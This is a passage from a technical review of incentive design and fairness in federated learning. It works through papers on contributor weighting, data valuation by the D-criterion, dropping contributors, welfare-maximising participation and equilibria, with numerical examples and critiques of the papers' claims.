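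The organiser then looks for weights that meet everyone's requirement, or come as close as possible. It considers several sets of weights and tries to make each contributor's average accuracy across them meet that contributor's requirement. The method assumes that accuracy rises more and more slowly as weight increases, then eventually falls. On such a curve, accuracy at the average weight is at least as high as the average accuracy, which leaves a safety margin. If nobody would be satisfied, the organiser picks one contributor at random and gives it enough weight to stay.

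Yashwanth and colleagues report that their method keeps more contributors and improves the shared model, but they leave out the costs of taking part and assume that contributors report honestly. A contributor could probably get more weight in training by exaggerating the accuracy it needs.

### Results for individual contributors

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested the three objectives with 10 or 20 simulated contributors whose data differed. The table shows average accuracy across contributors, with the worst-served contributor's accuracy in brackets.

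| Task | Weighted average | Worst-group | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 63.6% (53.5%) | 64.3% (56.2%) | **64.8% (58.1%)** |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 29.9% (25.3%) | 30.3% (25.5%) | **31.8% (28.9%)** |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 16.1% (11.1%) | 16.4% (11.3%) | **18.0% (12.6%)** |
| Next letter in Shakespeare | 50.5% (48.2%) | **52.5% (49.9%)** | 52.3% (49.5%) |

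Proportional fairness helped the worst-served contributor in every task, and the best-served one lost almost nothing. With 10 classes, the best-served contributor had 72.7% accuracy under proportional fairness and 72.4% under the weighted average. But an objective designed to minimise average error should be hard to beat on average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that federated averaging may have had trouble finding the best model, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with fairness.

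The worst-group objective can fail when a group has few records. Zhang and colleagues describe two contributors with data from the same population, where a simple rule is right 90% of the time. One contributor has only four records, which all happen to be exceptions to the rule. No simple rule is right more than half the time for both contributors, so training with the worst-group objective may produce one that is no better than chance for either. Proportional fairness avoids this problem if the contributor with odd records has a small share of the data, but it then also gives little weight to a small group that really is different.

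In *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, Carey and Wu (2025) gave five simulated contributors different shares of ambiguous images. They call the contributor with the noisiest data the least advantaged, so their results are about data quality, not small or demographic groups. To measure noise, each contributor first trains a model alone and calculates how uncertain the model's predictions are.

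Carey and Wu then adjust the objective to fit four theories of justice. The utilitarian version gives more weight to clean data, and the egalitarian version gives more to noisy data. The version based on John Rawls' difference principle also makes large errors count disproportionately. The desert version aims to give contributors with cleaner data higher accuracy. In the table, the "all" column shows accuracy on a separate set of clean images, and the other columns show each contributor's accuracy on its own kind of data.

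| Objective | Digits: all | Noisiest | Cleanest | Road signs: all | Noisiest | Cleanest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | – | 91.0% | **96.4%** | – | 89.4% | 98.1% |
| Weighted average | 93.8% | 87.3% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 93.6% | 97.1% |
| Worst-group | 91.0% | **91.2%** | 91.3% | 97.0% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Proportional fairness | 91.7% | 89.1% | 94.1% | 98.0% | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| Utilitarian | **94.3%** | 82.1% | 96.2% | **98.4%** | 96.3% | **98.6%** |
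| Egalitarian | 92.4% | 90.1% | 93.7% | 98.0% | **97.9%** | 97.6% |
| Difference principle | 90.4% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 87.5% | 75.1% |
| Desert | 88.2% | 64.7% | 95.6% | 89.4% | 46.3% | 98.3% |

On digits, none of the objectives gave both the noisiest and the cleanest contributor a better model than they could train alone. The worst-group objective left the noisiest contributor slightly better off than training alone, while the cleanest lost five percentage points. On road signs, the utilitarian version did better than training alone for both, although the cleanest contributor's gain was within the variation between runs.

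These comparisons favour training alone, because each contributor mostly had data from only some classes and was tested here on those same classes. When tested on clean images of every class, models trained alone averaged 66% to 77% on digits and 46% to 72% on road signs, far below most of the shared models. A hospital that expects new kinds of patient therefore has much more reason to join than one that does not.

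The version based on the difference principle made the noisiest contributor worse off than the weighted average did, by six points on road signs. Carey and Wu still count it as a success because their measure compares the noisiest contributor's change with everyone else's, and the other contributors lost about 14 points on average. But Rawls' principle allows inequalities that benefit the least advantaged, and the noisiest contributor did not benefit by losing less than the others.

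### Valuing data by the information it adds

A group with unusual data can also gain if the organiser rewards contributors for how much information they add instead of how many records they supply. Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023), in *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*, developed a theory of such contributions for linear models. One of their examples is national cancer registries that pool data on rare cancers, although each is mainly responsible for its own population.

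A record's features, such as a patient's age and type of tumour, form a list of numbers $x_i$. If the contributors collect $w_i$ records with these features, the *D-criterion* measures their information as

$$\log\det\Big(\sum_i w_i\,x_i x_i^{\top}\Big).$$

The determinant (det) is large when the records cover many different combinations of features. In the simplest case, there are two kinds of record, and neither kind provides information about the other. The determinant is then the number of records of the first kind, $n_1$, multiplied by the number of the second, $n_2$, so information is $\log n_1 + \log n_2$.

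Suppose that a federation has 100 common records and 5 rare ones. A large group offers 50 more common records, and a small group offers 5 more rare ones. The information they add is

$$\log\frac{150}{100} \approx 0.41 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{10}{5} \approx 0.69.$$

If an organiser divided a budget of 11 in proportion to the information added, the large group would get 4.1 and the small group 6.9. Each rare record would earn about 17 times as much as a common one. If the organiser instead paid the same amount for every record, the small group would get only 1.

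Huang and colleagues favour the D-criterion because it aligns contributors' interests with those of the federation. If one contributor needs only common records and another only rare ones, each keeps collecting until the value of another record, $1/n$ after $n$ records, falls to the cost of collecting it. If their costs are equal, they collect the same number of records, and this even split also gives the federation the most information for a given total. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for equal costs, assuming that contributors also judge their own models by the D-criterion. They show that four other common criteria can lead to an inefficient mix.

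Even so, contributors free-ride if their data is redundant or someone else can collect the same kinds of record more cheaply. To prevent this, the organiser can use a form of accuracy shaping: it sets each contributor a quota and trains the model of anyone who falls short on only part of the data. If $c_k$ is contributor *k*'s cost per record and $r_k$ the number of independent features it needs to learn about, the share of the data used for its model is

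$$\gamma_k = \exp\Big(-\frac{c_k}{r_k}\times\text{number of missing records}\Big).$$

For example, suppose a contributor needs to learn about one feature and each record costs it 0.01 to collect. Collecting 50 records too few saves it 0.5, but its model then uses only 61% of the data, which lowers the model's value by exactly 0.5. The shortfall also reduces the total amount of data, so the contributor is better off meeting its quota.

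As under the original accuracy shaping, every contributor gets the same utility as it would by training alone. Huang and colleagues conclude that everyone benefits equally, but under their measure of utility that benefit is zero. Contributors with rare data therefore earn no more than others. The D-criterion could support higher payments for them, as in the example with a budget of 11, but that would need a separate payment rule.

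Such payments would also need safeguards. The D-criterion depends on a record's features but not its label, so a rare record with a false label would count as much as one with the correct label. If only one group has a certain kind of record, its data has unlimited value under this criterion, because the measured information is minus infinity without it, and the organiser would need to cap the payment.

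Carey and Wu's desert version could treat the same group very differently, because it judges a contribution by how certain the predictions are. A hospital with unusual patients may have data that is hard to classify, even if its records are accurate. The hospital would then look like a poor contributor and could get a worse model than it would have alone, as the noisiest contributor did on road signs.

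### Dropping contributors between rounds

The organiser can also decide during training which contributors to keep. In Travadi, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness Dynamics in Federated Learning*, a contributor's benefit from a round is the improvement in the model's accuracy on its own data, and its cost depends mainly on how much new data it collects. After each round, the organiser may permanently drop contributors whose costs exceeded their benefits. It chooses whom to keep by maximising

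$$\text{net gain of those kept} - \mu\times\frac{\text{contributions of those dropped}}{\text{contributions of those kept}}.$$

A higher μ makes the organiser more lenient towards contributors with useful data. The contributors who remain make budget-balanced payments so that each receives a share of the net gain proportional to its contribution.

In an example from Travadi and colleagues, contributors 1 and 2 each lose 0.05 in a round and contributor 3 gains 0.15. Their contributions are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The organiser has four options:

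| Dropped | Net gain | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 − 1.5 μ |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 − 0.11 μ |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 − μ |
| Nobody | 0.05 | 0.05 |

It drops both loss-makers if μ is below about 0.036, only contributor 2 if μ is between that and 0.45, and nobody if μ is higher. If a lenient organiser keeps everyone, contributor 3 has to pay the others 0.13 out of its gain of 0.15, and may therefore leave.

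Travadi and colleagues simulated five contributors for up to 15 rounds and repeated each experiment 100 times. When 30% of one contributor's labels were false, the organiser dropped it very early. But it also tended to drop a contributor that collected five times as much data as each of the others, especially when the task was to recognise digits. A contributor that collected half as much as the others stayed longer than they did.

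The large contributor is at a disadvantage because of how the experiment counts costs and benefits. All five contributors had the same kind of data and got about the same benefit from each round. At the assumed cost of 0.0002 per record, the large contributor needed accuracy to rise by six percentage points in a round to break even, while the others needed only 1.2. The organiser identifies contributors that are making a loss before it makes any payments, so it can drop one whose costs the others would have been willing to cover. A small group whose data is expensive to collect could be dropped for the same reason, however much it adds to the model.

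Dropping contributors who make a loss raises welfare in the current round, but more lenient settings gave higher total welfare in later rounds because they kept some contributors whose losses were only temporary.

### Equal accuracy and total welfare

Making accuracy more equal can lower total welfare. In the two-group example, the worst-group objective lowers average utility from 0.84 to 0.75. On road signs, the version based on the difference principle reduced accuracy on clean images from 97.7% to 85.3%. But the loss depends on how far the organiser pushes for equality. The egalitarian version raised the noisiest contributor's accuracy by four points over the weighted average without lowering accuracy for anyone else in the table. Accuracy on clean images is also a poor measure of contributors' own welfare, since some of them need a model for noisy images.

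Defenders of more equal accuracy can reply that badly served groups leave and take their data with them. Zhang and colleagues and Carey and Wu did not let contributors leave, so their experiments can't test this. Cho and colleagues let contributors leave, and their method for keeping more of them also led to much higher average accuracy. The results of Yashwanth and colleagues also support this reply.

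A group may also leave before the model becomes good enough for it. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* finds that, for hundreds of rounds, contributors can do worse than they would alone. It proposes a grace period, announced in advance, after which the organiser guarantees that taking part is worthwhile. After this period, contributors did at least as well as they would have alone in nearly all rounds. The guarantee did not reduce overall performance when data heterogeneity was low or moderate, but it reduced accuracy somewhat when heterogeneity was severe.

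How much a group's departure matters depends on whether its data helps anyone else. In the two-group example, B's data does not help A, so A's utility rises to 1.00 if B leaves. Average utility is then 0.89, higher than under any shared model, even though B's members get only 0.45 each. B's departure would lower the average below its level under proportional fairness only if losing B's data reduced A's utility below 0.92.

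The majority can also leave. Under the difference principle, the contributor with the cleanest road-sign data had 75% accuracy, compared with 98% when it trained alone. If it left, the contributors with noisy data would lose the data that could help them most.

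## When welfare is highest with everyone taking part

Whether the last people to join should take part depends on what they add once everyone else has joined. They usually face the greatest burden in taking part or have the data that fits worst, and by then the model may have little left to learn from them. An organiser that wants the highest welfare should therefore not automatically aim for full participation.

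### A test for full participation

Let $x_g$ be the share of group *g*'s members who join, starting with those who have the lowest costs. Welfare *W* is concave in these shares if, roughly speaking, additional joiners from any mix of groups add less and less. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so for any set of shares,

$$W(x) \le W(1) + \sum_g \frac{\partial W(1)}{\partial x_g}\,(x_g - 1),$$

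where $W(1)$ is welfare when everyone joins. No share can exceed 1, so $x_g - 1$ is never positive. If every derivative is zero or positive at full participation, nothing on the right-hand side can exceed $W(1)$, and no other shares do better. If one derivative is negative, welfare rises when a few members of that group stay out.

Each derivative is positive if the group's last member adds more to everyone's benefit than it costs that member to join. Let $b_g$ be what the last member adds for everyone together, itself included, and $h_g$ the highest cost in the group. Full participation is then best exactly when

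$$b_g \ge h_g \quad\text{for every group } g.$$

The test can mislead if welfare is not concave. In *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (2026), for example, welfare is highest when either all members of a group join or none do.

The same reasoning applies if contributors choose how much data to give. In the model of Alkarmi and colleagues, each contributor has a limited amount of data, and giving all of it is best for everyone if

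$$\beta \sum_k \frac{w_{ki}}{(1+d_k)^{\beta+1}} \ge \gamma_i \quad\text{for every contributor } i.$$

The left side is the value to all contributors of one more unit of *i*'s data, and $\gamma_i$ is the cost of that unit. The term $d_k$ is the useful data available to *k* when everyone shares all their data. The guarantee that nobody loses under externality payments does not cover full participation.

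In the example of ten identical contributors who share a model, β and all the weights are 1 and a unit costs 0.01. If each contributor holds τ units, the test is

$$\frac{10}{(1+10\tau)^2} \ge 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau \le 3.06.$$

If each of the ten held 5 units and contributed them all, welfare would drop slightly, from 9.38 to 9.30. With 10 units each, it would be 8.90, about the same as when the ten free-ride. All ten can still take part in these cases, but welfare is higher if they contribute only some of their data.

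The limit falls as the federation grows. With 100 such contributors, giving everything is best only if each holds at most 0.99 units. The limit is higher if contributors' data is less useful to one another. It rises to 6.73 units if each of the ten finds the others' data a tenth as useful as its own, and to 9 units if each finds it useless. A federation of similar hospitals therefore has enough data sooner than one whose members have little in common.

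### What full participation costs

In the two-group example, the 80 members of group A have costs of up to 1 and the 20 members of group B have costs of up to 3. Everyone should join only if the last member of A adds at least 1 and the last member of B adds at least 3. The organiser also has to pay people to join, and the budget it needs depends on how well it can tell them apart. The last two columns of the table show the average payment minus the average cost.

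| What the organiser pays | Budget | Gain in A | Gain in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to everyone | 300 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 to members of A, 3 to members of B | 140 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Each person's true cost | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Welfare is the same in all three cases, because the same people join and bear the same costs of 70. But under a single payment, two thirds of the money goes to members of A as gain beyond their costs, even though the organiser set the payment at 3 only to attract the last member of B.

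A budget of 20 is far too small for full participation under any of these arrangements. It limits what the organiser can achieve but doesn't change how to determine which outcome is best. The next table assumes that a joiner from A always adds 1. Welfare is then highest when everyone in A joins, along with everyone in B whose cost is no higher than what a joiner from B adds.

| A joiner from B adds | Best share of B | Budget for the best outcome | Welfare at the best outcome | Welfare if everyone joins | Highest welfare with a budget of 20 |
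|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 86.7 | 43.3 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 67% | 106.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 36.2 |
| 3 | 100% | 140.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.9 |

In the first row, an organiser who used a budget of 140 to bring in everyone would achieve welfare of 30.0, less than the 31.6 that a well-spent budget of 20 can achieve. In the third row, full participation raises welfare by more than 60% over what the small budget achieves.

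These figures treat the budget as a transfer that costs nothing to raise. If each unit of outside money costs society an extra κ, for example because taxes discourage work, and the organiser makes one offer per group, the test becomes

$$b_g \ge (1 + 2\kappa)\,h_g.$$

The factor is 2κ because a higher offer goes to everyone in the group, including those who would have joined for less. If κ is 0.1, the last member of A has to add at least 1.2 and the last member of B at least 3.6.

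In an auction, payments also rise faster than participation. Yashwanth and colleagues, whose own method uses no payments, calculated what an organiser would spend on ten contributors of equal quality over 100 rounds. Bids range evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 per round, and each winner receives the lowest losing bid.

| Contributors hired | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 68 | 259 | 523 | 682 | 1,055 | 1,268 |

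Hiring nine contributors instead of five takes 2.4 times the budget. Hiring the ninth adds 213 to the bill, but only about 132 of that covers the ninth's costs, assuming honest bids. The other 81 is extra gain for the winners. An organiser that wants to save money will therefore stop hiring sooner than one that wants the highest welfare. The auction can never hire all ten, because a losing bid sets the price. An organiser that knows nobody's cost exceeds 1.5 could instead offer everyone that amount, for a total of 1,500.

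### Contributors spread along a line

Full participation can also fail to maximize welfare when taking part places no burden on contributors, because data that fits poorly makes the model worse for others. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, study this with *m* contributors who each have *n* records. A single number, the mean $\mu_i$, describes contributor *i*'s data, and neighboring means are Δ apart. For example, the contributors could be hospitals whose patients' average ages are evenly spaced.

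Each contributor either joins the federation or trains alone, and wants the lowest possible error. If *k* contributors join and the average of their means is $\bar\mu$, the errors are

$$\frac{a}{kn} + |\mu_i - \bar\mu| \ \text{ for a member,} \qquad \frac{a}{n} \ \text{ for a contributor who trains alone.}$$

The number *a* depends on the learning problem. The first term of a member's error falls as the federation gets more data, and the second is the distance between the member's own data and the federation's average. There are no payments, and welfare is minus the sum of all errors.

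Yi and colleagues prove that at any equilibrium, no contributor outside the federation has a mean between those of two members. If one did, its mean would be no further from the federation's average than that of the more distant of the two members, and joining would pull the average towards it. Its error would therefore be lower than that of the more distant member, who is already content to stay, so it would join too.

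The number of members follows from the contributors at the edge. In a run of *k* neighbours, the two outermost are $(k-1)\Delta/2$ from the average. They stay if

$$\frac{a}{kn} + \frac{(k-1)\Delta}{2} \le \frac{a}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \le \frac{2a}{n\Delta}.$$

The nearest outsider is $(k+1)\Delta/2$ from the average. It gains by joining only if this distance is less than $a/n$, so it stays out if $k + 1 \ge 2a/(n\Delta)$. The equilibrium number of members is therefore $2a/(n\Delta)$, rounded down, or everyone if this exceeds $m$. Nobody joining is also always an equilibrium, because a sole member would have only its own data.

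For 25 contributors with *n* = 100 and *a* = 790, training alone gives an error of 7.9, and the ratio is 15.8/Δ. All 25 join if the spacing Δ is below 0.632. At a spacing of 2, the ratio is 7.9 and seven join. The table also gives the number of members that maximizes welfare, calculated from the same formulas, and how much a federation of that size reduces total error compared with everyone training alone.

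| Spacing | Members at equilibrium | Members with highest welfare | Reduction in total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 111.6 |
| 0.65 | 24 | 25 | 88.2 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 54.6 |
| 1.1 | 14 | 15 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 7.8 |

At a spacing of 2, the contributor in the middle of the federation reduces its error by 6.77, the two at the edge reduce theirs by only 0.77 each, and the 18 outside see no reduction. Contributors with more data also benefit less from the federation. If each had 200 records instead of 100, only three would join.

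### Why equilibrium and highest welfare nearly coincide

Yi and colleagues prove that welfare is highest exactly when the federation has its equilibrium number of members, if that number is unique and odd. This is surprising because contributors consider only their own error. The result holds because a newcomer affects the other members in two ways, and when the number of members is odd, these effects cancel if the newcomer is undecided about joining.

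When a newcomer joins *k* neighbours at one end, its data lowers their errors by a total of $a/(n(k+1))$. It also moves the average by half a step, closer to the members on its side and further from those on the far side. If *k* is odd, the member exactly in the middle also ends up further from the average, so the total distance rises by Δ/2. A newcomer is undecided when $(k+1)\Delta/2 = a/n$, and at that spacing the benefit and the harm to the others are equal, so the newcomer's own interest leads to the decision that is best for everyone.

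If *k* is even, nobody is in the middle and the changes in distance cancel out. The newcomer still brings useful data, so the others always gain in total. But a contributor may stay out even though joining would raise welfare. So when the equilibrium number is even, welfare is highest with one more member than will stay voluntarily.

At a spacing of 0.65, the missing member is the 25th. In the table, the error for training alone is 7.90.

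| Members | Error of an outermost member | Total error of all 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 7.49 | 109.5 |
| 24 | 7.80 | 109.4 |
| 25 | 8.12 | **109.3** |

Welfare is highest when all 25 contributors take part, but either of the two outermost would do better by leaving. When the 25th contributor joins the other 24, its own error rises by 0.216 and the others' errors fall by 0.316 in total. Its joining therefore passes the general test for raising welfare, because the others gain more than it loses.

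If money and error are on the same scale, paying each of the two outermost contributors about 0.22 is enough to keep them. The next two have errors of 7.47 and stay without being paid. The 23 in the middle could fund the payments by giving 0.019 each. Keeping the two outermost contributors lowers the error of each of the 23 by 0.027, so all 23 would still be better off.

Such payments are useful only when the spacing is between 0.632 and about 0.658. Below that range, everyone stays without them, and above it, welfare is higher without the last contributor. Even within the range, the benefit is small, because losing one member at a spacing of 0.65 raises total error by only 0.1.

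### Deciding round by round

At a spacing of 2, any seven neighbours can form the federation, so there are 19 different equilibria with seven members. Contributors could settle on one if they all knew one another's data and a coordinator picked the members. Yi and colleagues consider this unrealistic and propose a simpler rule. After each round, the organiser announces only the number of members and the average of their means. Everyone then decides at the same time whether they would have done better by making the other choice:

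- An outsider joins if its distance from the average is less than $a/n$.
- A member leaves if its distance from the average is more than $\frac{a}{n}\big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\big)$.

If at least one contributor takes part at the start, membership eventually stays within one contributor of an equilibrium. The proof again assumes that the equilibrium number is unique and odd. If nobody takes part at the start, nobody ever joins.

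Who ends up in the federation depends on who starts it. At a spacing of 2, if only contributor 10 takes part at first, the federation consists of contributors 7 to 13 after one round. If only contributor 1 does, it consists of contributors 1 to 7 after three rounds. Contributor 10's error is 1.13 in the first case and 7.90 in the second. Total welfare is the same in both cases, so an organiser who considers only the total has no reason to prefer either.

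Membership can also alternate indefinitely under the rule. If eight neighbours start, the two at the edge both leave, find that they would each do better inside, and both return. Total error alternates between 21.5 and 23.3 below the level for training alone, compared with 23.4 below it at the equilibrium. At a spacing of 0.65, membership also alternates, between 25 and 23, if all 25 start. Paying the two outermost contributors slightly more than 0.22 each would stop this.

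### Uneven spacing and separate federations

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that even spacing might influence their results, and cases where an equilibrium does not maximize welfare are easy to find. Suppose that 20 of the 25 contributors have a mean of 0 and the other five have a mean of 7. If everyone joins, the 20 have an error of 1.72 each and the five have 5.92. Nobody wants to leave, since training alone gives an error of 7.90. But total error is 63.9, compared with 47.4 if the five train alone, because their data moves the model away from what the 20 need. Full participation is therefore an equilibrium that lowers welfare, and a reward for joining would only give contributors more reason to stay.

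Both groups would do much better in separate federations, with errors of 0.40 for the group of 20 and 1.58 for the group of five. Yi and colleagues allow only one federation, which accounts for much of what contributors lose by staying out. With 25 contributors spaced 2 apart, five federations of five neighbours would reduce total error by 98.0, compared with 23.4 for a single federation of seven. Nobody would gain by training alone or moving to another federation. Everyone can therefore join a federation even when a single federation should leave most of them out.

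Contributors won't always sort themselves in the best way. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue, 2021) studies players who want the lowest error and can divide into several federations. In some settings every stable division also has the lowest total error, but not in others. The total error of the worst stable division is at most nine times the lowest possible. That guarantee is weak in practice, but the waste at equilibrium in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* has no upper limit.

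### Choosing between equilibria

If there are several equilibria, an organiser may want to steer contributors towards the best one. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian propose IncentFedAvg, a method meant to do this without payments. In every round, contributors train the model as usual and adjust their amount of data in the direction that raises their own utility. The adjustment also includes a small push, fading over time, towards lower "welfare loss".

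In the experiment on handwritten digits, the three of five contributors who settled at their maximum gave 46,000 images in total, and the other two withheld all 14,000 of theirs. Maleki and colleagues describe this as the welfare-maximising equilibrium. Their measure of welfare loss, however, is

$$h(N) = \log\big(1 + e^{N_1 + \dots + N_5}\big),$$

where $N_i$ is the number of images from contributor *i*. It leaves out contributors' benefits and costs. It also rises with the total amount of data, and the method minimises it, so among several equilibria it would favour the one with the least data. Maleki and colleagues say that it rewards large total participation, which is the opposite. Their proof also requires this measure to be strictly convex, but it cannot distinguish between equilibria with the same total, so it does not meet that condition.

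The error probably had little effect on the result of this experiment, because there was almost certainly only one equilibrium. Benefits and costs both rise in proportion to the amount of data, so a contributor's best choice does not depend on what the others do. Each additional image from contributor *i* brings *i* a fixed benefit $W_{ii}$ at a cost of $\theta_i$, so *i* contributes everything if $W_{ii}$ is higher and as little as possible if $\theta_i$ is higher. There could be more than one equilibrium only if the two were exactly equal for some contributor.

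The general test gives a better measure of whether the two should have stayed. Another image from contributor *j* is worth $\sum_i W_{ij}$ to all five together, so full participation is best if

$$\sum_i W_{ij} \ge \theta_j \quad\text{for every contributor } j.$$

$W_{ij}$ is the chance that an image drawn from *i*'s data and one drawn from *j*'s show the same digit. If all five contributors had equal numbers of every digit, each $W_{ij}$ would be 0.1. A contributor with a cost of 0.2 per image would then give nothing, even though each of its images would be worth 0.5 to the federation. If the two who left had this cost, their 14,000 images would have added 4,200 to welfare, and a payment of slightly more than 0.1 per image would have brought them in.

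## When some groups should get the model without training it

A finished model costs almost nothing to copy, so an organiser can give it to contributors who did not help train it. Phone keyboards already work roughly this way. According to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), only a small subset of phones trains in each round. Google deploys the model after several thousand rounds, presumably also to phones that never trained it.

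If everyone gets the model, the organiser can choose who trains it purely by what they add and what they cost. Suppose that a model with error ε is worth $U(\varepsilon)$ to each of *N* contributors, and that $K_g$ members of group *g* train it at a cost of $C_g$ each. Welfare is then

$$N\,U(\varepsilon) - \sum_g K_g C_g.$$

The previous section's test for full participation required welfare to be concave, so that each additional contributor adds less than the one before. In *Social Welfare Maximization for Federated Learning with Network Effects*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue that the opposite can happen, with a group's first members making the model worse and later members improving it. The same four researchers developed the theory further in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (2026).

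### How one more trainer changes the error

Contributors in this theory fit linear models with *d* features. The noise in their data has variance γ², and σ² measures how much the true patterns differ between contributors. If *K* contributors train in total, and those from group *g* have $D_g$ records each, the error is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{d\gamma^2}{K^2}\sum_g \frac{K_g}{D_g} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\sigma^2.$$

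As in Donahue and Kleinberg's model, the first term comes from noise and the second from differences between contributors. Comparing the error before and after a contributor with *D* records joins shows that it does not rise if

$$\frac1D \le \frac{2K+1}{K^2}\sum_g \frac{K_g}{D_g} - \frac{K+1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{d\gamma^2}.$$

Later members of a group can have the opposite effect from the first. As more and more of them join, the error approaches σ². It ends up falling towards σ² if each has fewer than $d\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ records, and rising towards it if each has more. There are therefore four patterns:

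| Records per member | First member lowers the error | First member raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than $d\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ | Later members lower it too | It rises at first, then falls |
| More than $d\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ | It falls at first, then rises | Later members raise it too |

### All of a group or none of it

If all contributors draw their data from the same distribution, σ² is zero. Five contributors with 300 records each then have an error of 0.00067, measured in units of $d\gamma^2$. If three contributors with 50 records each join them, the error nearly doubles:

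$$\frac{1}{8^2}\Big(\frac{5}{300} + \frac{3}{50}\Big) \approx 0.00120.$$

With ten such newcomers, the error is 0.00096, still 44% higher than without them. It would take 20 newcomers to bring the error back to its original level.

Recruiting only part of a group can be a mistake. In a group with 120 records per member, the first member to join the original five raises the error slightly, to 0.00069, but adding all five of the group's members lowers it to 0.00058. Li and colleagues prove that if no group has more than $d\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ records per member, welfare is highest when each group trains either in full or not at all.

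This result also depends on an assumption about the value of a better model:

$$(\varepsilon - \sigma^2)\,U''(\varepsilon) + 2U'(\varepsilon) \ge 0.$$

In the simplest case, with one group and identical distributions, this assumption means each additional record is worth at least as much as the last. If adding one more trainer is worthwhile, adding the next is too, until the group runs out of members. Li and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that errors become harder to reduce as a model improves, which makes further reductions more valuable.

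Most of the theory in the earlier sections instead assumes diminishing returns, and the result fails under that assumption. In the example of ten identical contributors who share a model worth $1 - 1/(1+S)$ to each, suppose each holds 5 units of data and must use all or none of it. Welfare is 9.38 if six of them train and all ten get the model, but 9.30 if all ten train.

### Whether the averaging rule causes the harm

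Accurate data from the same distribution can make a model worse here because the formula describes a plain average of separately trained models. A model trained on $D_k$ records has an error of $d\gamma^2/D_k$ from noise. A plain average of *K* models gives each a weight of $1/K$, so a model trained on 50 records counts as much as one trained on 300.

Federated averaging normally weights each model by its amount of data. With identical distributions, the error is then

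$$\sum_k \Big(\frac{D_k}{\sum_j D_j}\Big)^2 \frac{d\gamma^2}{D_k} = \frac{d\gamma^2}{\sum_j D_j},$$

which falls with every additional record. The table compares the two rules.

| Who trains | Plain average | Weighted by data size |
|---|---|---|
| Five with 300 records | 0.00067 | 0.00067 |
| The five, plus three with 50 | 0.00120 | 0.00061 |
| The five, plus ten with 50 | 0.00096 | 0.00050 |
| The five, plus one with 120 | 0.00069 | 0.00062 |
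| The five, plus five with 120 | **0.00058** | 0.00048 |
| All 20 | 0.00065 | **0.00038** |

The ten contributors with 50 records should stay out of training under the plain average, even if it costs them nothing. Under the weighted average, they always improve the model, so they should train if the improvement is worth their costs.

The 2026 paper is inconsistent here. It defines the shared model as the one that minimises a loss weighted by data size, which gives the last column, but its error formula gives the middle one. Li and colleagues extended that formula from *Think Locally, Act Globally* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which assumes that every device has the same amount of data. The two averages are identical under that assumption but differ when groups have different amounts.

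In an experiment on handwritten digits, the measured error rose when contributors with 50 images joined five with 300. It peaked with four newcomers and then fell. The paper says the formula also peaks at four. It peaks at three, but the values at three and four differ by less than half a percent. The description of the experiment does not give the averaging weights. If the devices used a plain average, the result supports the formula but does not justify excluding small contributors, because the organiser could change the weights instead.

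The model in this experiment was also far from fully trained. The step size shrank so quickly that 500 rounds moved the model about as far as seven rounds at the initial step size would have. The measured differences may therefore partly reflect how fast the model was learning.

When contributors' data differ, weighting by size is not always better than a plain average. In Donahue and Kleinberg's example with two small players and one large one, size weights give each small player an error of 1.55 and the large player 0.41. A plain average would give all three an error of 1.16. This would help the small players, but the large one would have a much stronger reason to leave, because its error is only 0.40 when it trains alone.

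### When data differ strongly

If some groups have more than $d\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ records per member, Li and colleagues conclude that groups with fewer should not train at all. Part of a data-rich group may then be enough, because additional members eventually make the model worse. The formula actually implies something more extreme. For trainers *k* with $D_k$ records each, it can be rewritten as

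$$\varepsilon = \sigma^2 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k\Big(\sigma^2 - \frac{d\gamma^2}{D_k}\Big).$$

For data-rich contributors, every term in the sum is positive, but a sum of *K* such terms divided by $K^2$ is always smaller than the largest term alone. The error is therefore lowest when the contributor with the most data trains by itself. A single trainer also costs less than several, so welfare is highest when exactly one data-rich contributor trains and everyone else receives its model, which is no longer federated learning.

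This conclusion assumes that the model serves buyers as well as it serves trainers. But the second term in the error formula measures how far the shared model is from the data of a contributor who helped to train it. A buyer's data has no influence on the model. If the buyer differs from the trainers as much as they differ from one another, the second term becomes

$$\frac{K+1}{K}\,\sigma^2,$$

which falls as more contributors train. The next table applies both versions, with a plain average, to a case where $d\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ is 200 records.

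| Who trains | Error for a trainer | Error for a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| One with 300 records | **0.0033** | 0.0133 |
| Five with 300 | 0.0047 | 0.0067 |
| Five with 300 and ten with 50 | 0.0056 | **0.0063** |

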